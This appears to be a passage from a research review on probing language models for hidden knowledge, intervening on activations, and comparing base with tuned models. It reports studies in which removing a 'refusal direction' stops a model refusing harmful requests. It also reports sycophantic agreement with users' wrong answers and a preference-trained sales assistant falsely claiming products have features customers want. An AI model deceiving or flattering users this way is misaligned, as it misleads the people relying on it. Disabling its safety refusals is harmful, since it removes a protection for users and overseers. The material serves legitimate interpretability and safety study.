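When a probe and an answer disagree, it would help to know whether the model had ever seen the fact. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, checked this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They sort answers by whether the training data covers the fact and whether the model answers correctly:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
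|---|---|---|
| Covered in training | robust memorization | knowledge attrition |
| Not covered in training | systematic generalization | epistemic void |

Hidden knowledge would belong under "knowledge attrition", where the model was trained on the fact but answers wrongly. In these cases, Ye and colleagues treat a strong internal signal as a sign that the model still contains the fact, and a weak one as a sign that later training erased it.

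Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about common entities and about rare ones whose names appear exactly once in the training text. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 86.5% of the common questions correctly and 53.6% of the rare ones, where guessing would give 25%. A linear probe scored 82.3% on the common questions and 84.3% on the rare ones. They conclude that the model had encoded the rare facts but often failed to retrieve them.

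The 84% and 54% aren't directly comparable, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The probe measures how well the activations separate correct from incorrect answers, while the model has to choose among four options. Recognising that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. They therefore rank each result among 24 conditions on the same measure. The probe's result on rare entities ranked 9th, and the model's accuracy ranked 23rd.

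That comparison depends on the probe. Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier scored 90.8% on common entities and 75.7% on rare ones for the same model, so the model's internal signal also weakened when facts were rare. Even the linear probe scored lower on rare entities (79.8%) than on common ones (83.2%) when the prompt contained five worked examples.

Comparing probe accuracy on facts inside and outside the training data gives better evidence that probes read stored knowledge. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the linear probe scored 80% and 83% on two sets of questions drawn from the training text, but 61% and 64% on two sets about later events. If the probe relied only on general features of right answers, its accuracy should have dropped less on the later events.

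The two groups of questions also differed in other ways. Ye and colleagues had another model write the first group from training passages, and took the second from news and current events. They then removed questions about later events if any of three models answered them correctly even once in 11 attempts, which made that group harder. They also checked for exposure by searching for exact strings, so they could miss facts that the training text worded differently.

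When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers, it was right 28.0% of the time on academic questions from the training data and 66.3% of the time on current events. Rejecting every answer would have given similar scores of 24.5% and 67.1%, because those are the shares of questions it had answered wrongly. Its higher score on the unfamiliar questions therefore probably comes from a strong lean towards rejection. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.8% and 53.5%, so it could judge its answers on material it had seen but was close to guessing on later events.

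### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe with enough labeled examples may learn a task itself, relying little on what the activations represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this, using probes that identify parts of speech. The control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing the assignments. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

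Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had looked highly selective in other tests scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones. That 19.8-point difference would have made it the least selective method in the comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random assignments make the task unnatural, because a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, and that the task is best solved by pure memorisation.

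For correctness probes, the original control is most useful where answers recur, because a probe can't learn the random labels of answers that appear only in the test from those of the training answers. For example, one record company can be the right answer to many questions, so a probe might learn which names are usually right. Giving each name a fixed random label would show how easily the probe can exploit such repetition.

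A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written-out solution will produce a correct answer when inserted into a run without the reasoning. Activations from early in the solution work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To check for this, the paper trains control probes on success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

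### Surface features and other models

Activations also encode the text itself, so a probe may be reading features that are visible without it. This is why ten such features matched or beat Villuri and colleagues' probes on written answers. Cho and colleagues tested whether answer length or exact wording could explain their probe's performance. A probe that used only answer length had an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, and the full probe still reached 0.926 on paraphrased answers to held-out questions. Both explanations are therefore unlikely, but the full probe could still be recognising myths, even when they are paraphrased.

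Gekhman and colleagues controlled for how probable an answer is by using wrong answers that the model itself had produced and comparing the probe with the generation probabilities. A probe that merely favoured probable text couldn't have ranked an answer the model never sampled first. But they don't report a baseline that uses only the text, a probe trained on answers without their questions, or a control with random labels.

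Such a baseline could matter here because every correct answer in the training set matched the dataset's own version of the name, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could have learned to favour names in the dataset's style, which is also the style of the correct answers added to the test. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses", the dataset's version, 0.465 and the equally acceptable "Volvo" only 0.080. But it gave "BMW" 0.024, so a cleanly formatted name wasn't enough to score well.

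Another useful baseline is a probe on a different model. If model B's activations predict whether model A's answers are right as well as model A's own activations do, the probe on A hasn't found information specific to A. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) subtracts the AUROC of the best probe on another model from that of the model's own probe, then divides the difference by the most it could be, which is 1 minus the other model's AUROC. With AUROCs of 0.80 for the other model and 0.85 for the model itself, the advantage is 0.05, or 25% of the possible 0.20.

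*Masked by Consensus* also cites research in which predictors trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes specific to each model. Other work it cites found that a model's internal states looked the same whether the model recalled a wrong fact or a right one. Both results suggest that a probe might detect difficult questions or uncertainty, which wouldn't help identify a falsehood that the model had learned as fact. Gekhman and colleagues' K is less open to this objection because it compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't affect how the answers are ranked.

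### Giving the output the same labels

Because the probe is trained on labeled answers, a fairer comparison would train the model on them too. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The probe's earlier lead on SciQ and CREAK therefore depended on comparing it with the outputs of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. But fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it could also have added knowledge that the original model lacked.

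Gekhman and colleagues report no equivalent test, so the labels could account for some of their 40% gap. Although the labels couldn't have taught the probe who is married to whom in the test questions, they could have taught it which combination of activations best indicates correctness on questions of this type. P(True) uses whatever combination the model learned in its earlier training. Adding labeled examples to the P(True) prompt, or fitting a small classifier to the three external scores, would show how much of the gap remains when the external methods also use labels.

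In some models, training on correctness labels doesn't fully explain the probe's advantage over P(True). Cho and colleagues also tested Burns's method, which finds a direction without those labels. On TruthfulQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.53 for P(True) and 0.92 for the labeled probe. For Qwen2-7B, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.80, 0.64 and 0.94. For the smallest GPT-2 model, however, Burns's method reached only 0.54, compared with 0.80 for the labeled probe.

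If a probe outperformed an output-based method with equal training and good controls, that would show that the activations contain more usable information about correctness than the output does. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers need to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

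## Changing the answer format or the activations to locate the failure

A probe can read information from a model's activations that has no effect on the model's answer. Suppose two numbers in an activation vector are both high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, but the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first will classify the answers well, but changing that number won't change any answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as one reason probing alone doesn't explain a model's behavior.

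Researchers can test whether a model uses what it knows by changing one thing at a time. They can change the instruction while the model judges the same input, or keep the prompt and change the activations by removing a component, adding one (steering), or copying in activations from another run (patching).

### Readable but unused

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed components from Gemma-2-9B while it followed an instruction to answer true/false questions incorrectly. They used a probe that reads truth from the activations and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of "features", each with its own direction. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes in them moved the model's True-minus-False margin. Only 12 features appeared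 in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

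Removing shared features didn't improve the model's accuracy on 800 statements. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features affect the answer, but this experiment doesn't show that they keep the model from giving a correct one.

In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the activations for the same parts of the image, but patching those activations had no effect.

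### The same answer under different instructions

Jang and colleagues at KAIST have a model answer a question and then judge its own answer. They keep the judged input fixed and change the instruction, such as by asking the model to reply "Yes" or "No", pick a letter, or respond to the negated question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", where "No" means that the answer is correct. The main tests cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

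Jang and colleagues average the final-layer activations for correct answers and for incorrect ones, and use the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. They fit the probe on the ordinary yes/no question and apply it unchanged to other instructions. Its AUROC falls from 0.815 on the ordinary question to 0.650 on the negated one.

Suppose, for example, that a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first reflects the model's judgement, and the second reflects the word it is about to output.

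| | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Wrong answer | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

On the ordinary question, the averages differ by (2, 4), so the probe adds the first number to twice the second. The right answer scores 5 and the wrong answer scores −5. On the negated question, the right answer scores −3 and the wrong answer scores 3, which reverses the ranking. But changing the instruction changes only the second number for each answer. If we remove that number from the probe, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer scores −1 under both instructions.

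Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so Jang and colleagues calculate the differences between instructions for many inputs, subtract the average difference, and find the directions along which the differences vary most. These directions, typically eight of them, span what they call the expression subspace. If w is the probe's direction and the columns of E are the directions of the subspace, the isolated judgement uses

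(I − EEᵀ)w,

which is w without the part that lies in the subspace. They estimated the subspace from five answer formats and from negated questions in two other tasks: whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe. The negated correctness question wasn't included. For the entailment and safety tests, they likewise left out each task's own negated question.

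| AUROC on the negated question | Model's own margin | Original probe | Isolated judgement | Probe fitted to this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

Finding the subspace requires no correctness labels, but fitting the probe does. With labels for two formats, in which A and B swap meanings, a simple average of the classes reached 0.794 on the negated correctness question. The subspace is about as accurate, so its advantage is that it needs fewer labels.

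The original probe and the model's own answers failed in different places. On trivia, negating the question barely changed the AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B's own margin (0.855 to 0.853), but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174, meaning it now usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. Someone using the probe as a lie detector could have concluded that the model believed the opposite of its mostly sound verdicts. On exam questions, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's own margin fell from 0.757 to 0.351, while the probe's fell only from 0.779 to 0.733.

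A probe fitted to correct answers may not track the model's own judgement, so Jang and colleagues also fitted one to the model's replies to the ordinary question, then removed the expression subspace. While the model processed the negated question, this probe predicted its verdict on the ordinary question with a median AUROC of 0.924 and its verdict on the negated question with 0.675. This suggests that many of the contradictory replies came from mishandling the negation rather than from a changed judgement. However, the comparison favours the ordinary verdicts because the probe was trained on them.

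The problem appears late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the original probe scores about 0.78 on both the ordinary and the negated question. Nine-tenths of the way through, it scores 0.813 on the ordinary question and 0.632 on the negated one.

### Steering the verdict

To test whether the probe's direction affects the verdict, Jang and colleagues added it to the activations three-quarters of the way through the network. One unit of steering equals the standard deviation of the training activations along that direction. They measured the change in the margin between the answers meaning "correct" and "incorrect".

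| Answer format | Change in margin per unit | Rise in "correct" verdicts from −1 to +1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes = correct, No = incorrect | 2.39 logits | 9.3 points |
| A = correct, B = incorrect | 1.30 logits | 4.3 points |
| B = correct, A = incorrect | 0.46 logits | 2.7 points |

Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, changed the margin by at most 0.005 logits. The probe's direction therefore does affect the verdict.

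If steering changed only the judgement, swapping the letters should make no difference. If the effects on meaning and letter choice add, the average of the two letter results, 0.88, would be the push towards "correct", and half their difference, 0.42, would be the push towards the letter A. Nine-tenths of the way through the network, steering towards "correct" with the letters swapped changed the margin by −0.16, slightly favouring "incorrect".

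These tests steered with the whole probe direction, including the part in the expression subspace, so they don't show that the isolated judgement drives the verdict. Jang and colleagues say their results separate judgement from expression in the activations but don't establish the mechanism. They leave intervening on each part separately to future work.

### Evidence against common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* combines a probe with interventions on questions where the evidence supplied contradicts common sense, as in the world where smoking prevents lung cancer. It sets three conditions for saying that a model's activations encode the right answer:

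- A linear probe recovers the answer that the evidence supports.
- The same probe gives the opposite answer when the researchers change the question so that the right answer flips, for example by swapping cause and effect.
- Two controls score at chance. A sham control repeats the procedure on questions about made-up things, and a random control uses random directions.

The researchers fit the probe on questions where the evidence agrees with common sense, then apply it unchanged to 80 questions where it doesn't. The gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's yes/no output.

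| Model | Probe | Output | Gap | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 | 0.619 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.519 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.988 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.994 | 0.525 | 0.469 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.506 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.586 |
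| Mistral 7B | 0.981 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.565 |

The random directions scored above 0.5 for every model, so the third condition holds only loosely, though the probe scored far higher. The paper acknowledges that the label the probe learned was partly tied to the format of the question. A probe fitted on one wording averaged only 0.672 on other wordings, although new probes fitted on each wording scored at least 0.95. At least two models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B, replied "Yes" to all 80 questions.

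The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5 7B uses the main direction along which its activations differ between a question and its cause–effect reversal. Removing this direction in the last layer shrank the difference in next-token probabilities for 30 such pairs by 96.3%, compared with 31.7% for the sham direction and less than 1% for a random one. The model's outputs seem to depend on this direction, but moving the activations along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to detect with 80 questions.

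Patching had a larger effect. The researchers took 42 questions that the model got wrong and replaced the last layer's activations at the final token with those from a similar question it had answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 0% to 57%, compared with 31% when the activations came from a random question. The researchers took this as partial evidence that the activations are sufficient to correct the answer. But the only step after the last layer turns these activations into logits, so the model gives the other question's answer. When that answer is also right for the original question, it doesn't show that the model could have used what it had computed about the original question.

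Changing the answer format also made a large difference. Qwen2.5 7B scored 26% when it had to say "Yes" or "No", and 99% when it chose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as lettered options. The right reply was always "Yes" in the first format and always the first option in the second, so the gap isn't clear evidence of a problem in expressing the answer. The model didn't always pick the first letter, since it scored below 40% when the lettered options were "Yes" and "No". But the researchers would need to swap the options to show how much of the 99% came from the correct option's position.

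### Trying to correct missed medical hazards

The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* tested whether interventions could turn a good internal signal into better advice. It used 200 case descriptions written by a physician and 200 real patient messages. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless ones.

The paper gets its 53-point gap by subtracting that detection rate from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. A like-for-like comparison would use the probe's detection rate at the same 40 false alarms. The paper reports enough to compare accuracy, which is 96.3% for the probe and 70.3% for the text, a difference of 26 points.

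Scoring the text also requires a rule that recognizes different wordings of the same advice. The original rule searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". A revised rule raised the detection rate to 72.9%, so about half of the 79 apparent misses were hazards the model had flagged in different words.

The probe may have had an easier task than it seems, because 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician-written half of the cases. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 even in the earliest layer, so much of its signal may come from the words in the case rather than from any medical assessment.

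The researchers tried four kinds of intervention. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass information through labeled medical concepts, which the researchers could switch on or off. The others changed Qwen's activations, either through sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazards or by steering in two neighbouring layers. The steering direction was the average activation for hazards the model detected minus the average for those it missed.

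| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering in layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering in layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
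| Qwen: steering in layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and the best result from changing hazard concepts came from switching them off. Strong steering led to a net gain of 15 detected hazards, but the researchers had no random control at that strength. At strength 5, steering in a random direction lost more detections than it gained. Steering may also have raised more false alarms, which the table would not show because it covers only real hazards.

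The paper concludes that the model has nearly perfect knowledge that these methods can't turn into action. But the steering direction was only moderately aligned with the one that separates hazards from harmless cases (a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction), so the experiment didn't directly test whether the model uses the signal the probe found. The sparse-autoencoder intervention produced zero changes. The paper suggests that later layers compensated for it, but the intervention could also have never taken effect.

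### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, had more success by giving each question its own correction. They train one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, then makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the second probe the same scores as the first. If h is the activation vector and the columns of W are the prediction probe's directions, the new vector is

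h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p),

where k and p are the two probes' scores for the options. For example, if the knowledge probe favours option C and the prediction probe favours A, the change makes the prediction scores favour C too. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
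| Bias questions about age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| School maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

On most tests of factual knowledge, the probe was less than one percentage point more accurate than the model, so there was little to correct. Probes trained on one dataset often didn't help on another. When Qwen wrote free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

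Park and colleagues conclude that many errors come from misalignment between knowledge and prediction rather than missing knowledge. The experiment shows that the prediction directions affect the model's choice. But the knowledge scores come from a probe trained on correct answers, so KAPPA also adds information the probe learned from those labels. On the bias questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Some of the probe's advantage could come from learning how often that option is right.

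A useful control would be to take the knowledge scores from a probe on a different model and feed them through the same prediction directions. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement wouldn't be evidence that the first model had known the answers.

### What success and failure imply

A successful intervention shows that the output depends on what the researchers changed, provided that random changes of the same size have less effect. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on what they changed, because steering can push activations to values they would never otherwise reach. Removing a component is a better test of normal use. Researchers also need to check which answers change, because an intervention that makes a model output "hazard" more often will correct some misses even if it adds no information about which cases are dangerous.

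A failed intervention has more possible explanations than a successful one. The model may not use the information the probe detects, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction, layer or strength. The same information may also be present elsewhere in the activations, so changing one copy makes no difference. Until some intervention works, the probe's accuracy is evidence that the information is present, but not that it affected the model's output.

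Changing the answer format can locate a failure without access to the activations. If a model judges the same answers well when "Yes" means correct but badly when "No" means correct, it probably has trouble mapping its judgement to the right word. Correcting an answer by steering the activations is less informative about the cause, because the same intervention might work both on a model that mishandles a negated question and on one that conceals its judgement.

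## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

If a model misjudges a question or overstates a claim, the fault may come from tuning or from pretraining. Developers of open models often release both the base and tuned versions, so researchers can ask both the same questions, or apply the same probe or intervention to both, and compare the results. Tuning changes the weights but normally not the architecture, so layer 12 of one model corresponds to layer 12 of the other, and researchers can try a direction fitted to one model's activations on the other's.

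Sometimes the comparison shows that tuning did not cause a problem. The base version of Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, for example, answered YES to nearly everything, just as the tuned version did.

### What else differs between the two models

A difference between a base model and its tuned version is good evidence about tuning only if everything else stays the same, which is hard to arrange. Tuned models use a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, but base models don't. If the base model gets plain text and the tuned model gets the same text inside a template, either the training or the template could explain a difference between them.

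Base models also often fail at a task when given only an instruction, so researchers add worked examples to the prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, explain that the scores still aren't comparable because the base model sees a few examples, while the tuned model has trained on far more, some from closely related tasks. They instruction-tuned 90 models and tested whether the two versions do well on the same tasks, rather than which one scores higher. The tuned models' performance correlated significantly with that of the base models given examples, and the researchers conclude that pretraining limits both in a similar way. But a correlation would also appear if some tasks were hard for every model, so it is weak evidence about whether any particular piece of knowledge survived tuning.

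Most tuned models have been through several stages of training, so comparing one with its base model measures the combined effect of those stages. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) try to separate the stages in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compare the base model Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's final Instruct version and with a version that has had only instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning). The instruction-tuned version is a separate fine-tune of the same base model on a public dataset, rather than a checkpoint from Meta's training. Differences between the two tuned models could therefore come from either the data or the training stages.

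Tuning can also teach new facts. If a tuned model correctly answers a question that its base version got wrong, it may have learned the answer during tuning instead of becoming better at expressing what it already knew.

### Moving activations from one model to the other

Du and colleagues first looked for where each model stores the information it uses to judge whether a statement is true. They used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They began each prompt with four labeled examples so that the base model would also reply TRUE or FALSE.

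The researchers patch activations from the true statement into a run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and measure log(P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)). If a patch raises this value, the model's answer depends on information at that layer and token.

This gives a map of layers and tokens for each model. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher, including on facts from the fine-tuning data. The maps are coarse because the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to tenths. Individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

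Patching between the models was less symmetrical. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. So if a probe trained on the base model fails to find a fact in the tuned model, the fact may not be lost, because the tuned model may represent it in a way the base model never did.

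### Truth directions and refusal directions

Du and colleagues found a truthfulness direction by averaging the activations for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. They fitted one direction on the base model and another on the Instruct model, then tested both on the Instruct model. Each test used a type of statement that they had left out of the fitting.

The table gives each direction's accuracy as a probe and its effect when the researchers use it to steer the answer. An effect of 1 means that steering moved P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) all the way to the opposite extreme. For example, if steering raised the average for false statements from −0.6 to 0.84, an increase of 1.44 out of a possible 1.6, the effect would be 0.9.

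| Statements about | Probe accuracy, tuned direction (%) | Probe accuracy, base direction (%) | Steering effect, tuned direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translation | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
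| General facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction works about as well as the tuned model's own, which is good evidence that tuning left the direction in place. It is less clear what the direction represents. Du and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model outputs TRUE or FALSE, and count steering as successful when it moves the output towards the other word. The direction may therefore combine a judgement about truth with preparation to output a certain word, as Jang and colleagues' original probe did before they removed the expression subspace. Repeating the experiment with different answer words would help separate the two. The statements are also simple, so the experiment doesn't test whether the direction still classifies statements correctly when the tuned model's answer is wrong.

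Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues fitted a refusal direction in the same way, using 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They removed it while the model processed harmful requests to see if the model would stop refusing, and added it for harmless requests to see if the model would start. The table shows the share of 100 test requests that each model refused.

| Direction used | Instruct, harmful | Instruct, harmless | Fine-tuned only, harmful | Fine-tuned only, harmless |
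|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| The model's own | 1% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% | 99% | 85% |

The base direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model, but adding it to the fine-tuned model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the base direction from the fine-tuned model had no effect, though removing the fine-tuned model's own direction had little effect either. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so its "refusal" direction may mostly reflect the difference in subject matter between the harmful and harmless requests.

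A refusal is a simple case of a model leaving out information it may have. In these models, tuning changed the direction that controls refusals but left the direction that separates true from false mostly unchanged. A tuned model could therefore keep its knowledge but stop outputting it.

### Confidence before and after tuning

Researchers noticed early on that tuning changes how confident a model is. As evidence, Du and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, and other work from that year in which tuned models were overconfident compared with base models.

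A model's confidence can change without any change in what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected a tuned model's overconfidence by dividing its logits by 2.5, which does not change the answers it prefers.

Du and colleagues tested whether the difference in confidence between base and tuned models comes from "entropy neurons", units in the last layers that scale the logits without changing their order, much as temperature does. They identified ten in each model and found that the base and tuned models mostly shared the same ones, with very similar weights. They conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference. But they compared the neurons' weights, not their activations, and the same neurons could scale the logits differently if tuning changed their inputs.

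### Agreeing with a user's mistake

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) selected multiple-choice science questions that a tuned model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model repeats it. They then copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, to see which parts of the network restored the right answer.

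In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion began to affect the activations at the last token around layer 12, but the model didn't settle on an answer until after layer 16. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small number of early heads carried the opinion. Replacing the output of four of these heads reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. Later heads retrieved the answer whether or not the user had given an opinion.

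Chen and colleagues next asked whether tuning had created these heads, but had trouble giving the base model an equivalent prompt because it has no chat template, and nothing in plain text establishes that "I" is a user and "you" is the model. They therefore inserted the wrong answer as a bare statement, "The answer is (B).", followed by "The answer is (" for the model to complete. For a fairer comparison, they gave the tuned model the same wording inside its template.

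| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, tuned against base | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, tuned | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Both groups of heads exist in the base model. Tuning barely changed the late heads but more than doubled the effect of the strongest early heads. Selecting the heads that are strongest in the tuned model would exaggerate such an increase, but the regression slope gives a check that doesn't depend on this selection. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spread of effects in the tuned model to the spread in the base model. This ratio was about 2 for the early heads (1.33/0.68) and 1.05 for the late heads.

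Some of the increase could come from the prompt format and not from the weights. The tuned model's template puts the wrong answer in a user's message, while the base model receives only a line of text that contradicts nothing. Running the tuned model without its template would help to show how much this difference matters. Chen and colleagues also divide each effect by the total shift that the opinion causes in that model, so a larger value means that a head accounts for a larger share of the shift, not necessarily that the opinion has more influence overall. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

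The late heads strongly represented the right answer when the user gave no opinion, but the user's wrong answer when the user gave one. This suggests that the opinion redirects the lookup, so the model never retrieves the right answer when it agrees with a mistake.

A vague challenge such as "Are you sure?" involved a different set of heads, several of which represented the original correct answer and seemed to push the output away from it. This looks more like suppression of something the model had worked out. But by then the conversation contains the model's correct first reply, so the heads may be reading the answer from that reply rather than recalling the fact.

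### Claims and beliefs in a sales conversation

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put the facts in the prompt. A model acts as a shopping assistant and can see the features of three products, while the customer, who wants a particular feature, sees only the prices. The researchers vary whether the cheapest product has that feature, lacks it or has no information listed about it.

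They compare Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, which here rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. They call the earlier version a base model, but in their examples it already replies as a polite assistant. The comparison therefore seems to isolate one later stage of tuning and use the same kind of conversation on both sides, which avoids some of the problems above. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

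| What the prompt says about the feature | Replies claiming the product has it, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Part of the change is a general lean towards telling the customer "yes", but the claims also became less sensitive to the facts. Before training, the odds of a positive claim were about 52 times as high when the product had the feature as when it lacked it. After training, they were 21 times as high. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised all three percentages but left that ratio roughly unchanged.

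Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. To measure belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and take the probability of its first answer token. To measure the claim, they have another language model read the assistant's reply and classify what it says about the feature. Their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, compares the two:

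index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of "true" claims. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation in which one variable takes only two values.

Suppose a model holds four statements true with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the reverse, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last are true, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index therefore can't distinguish an honest model from one that systematically lies, so Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to tell them apart.

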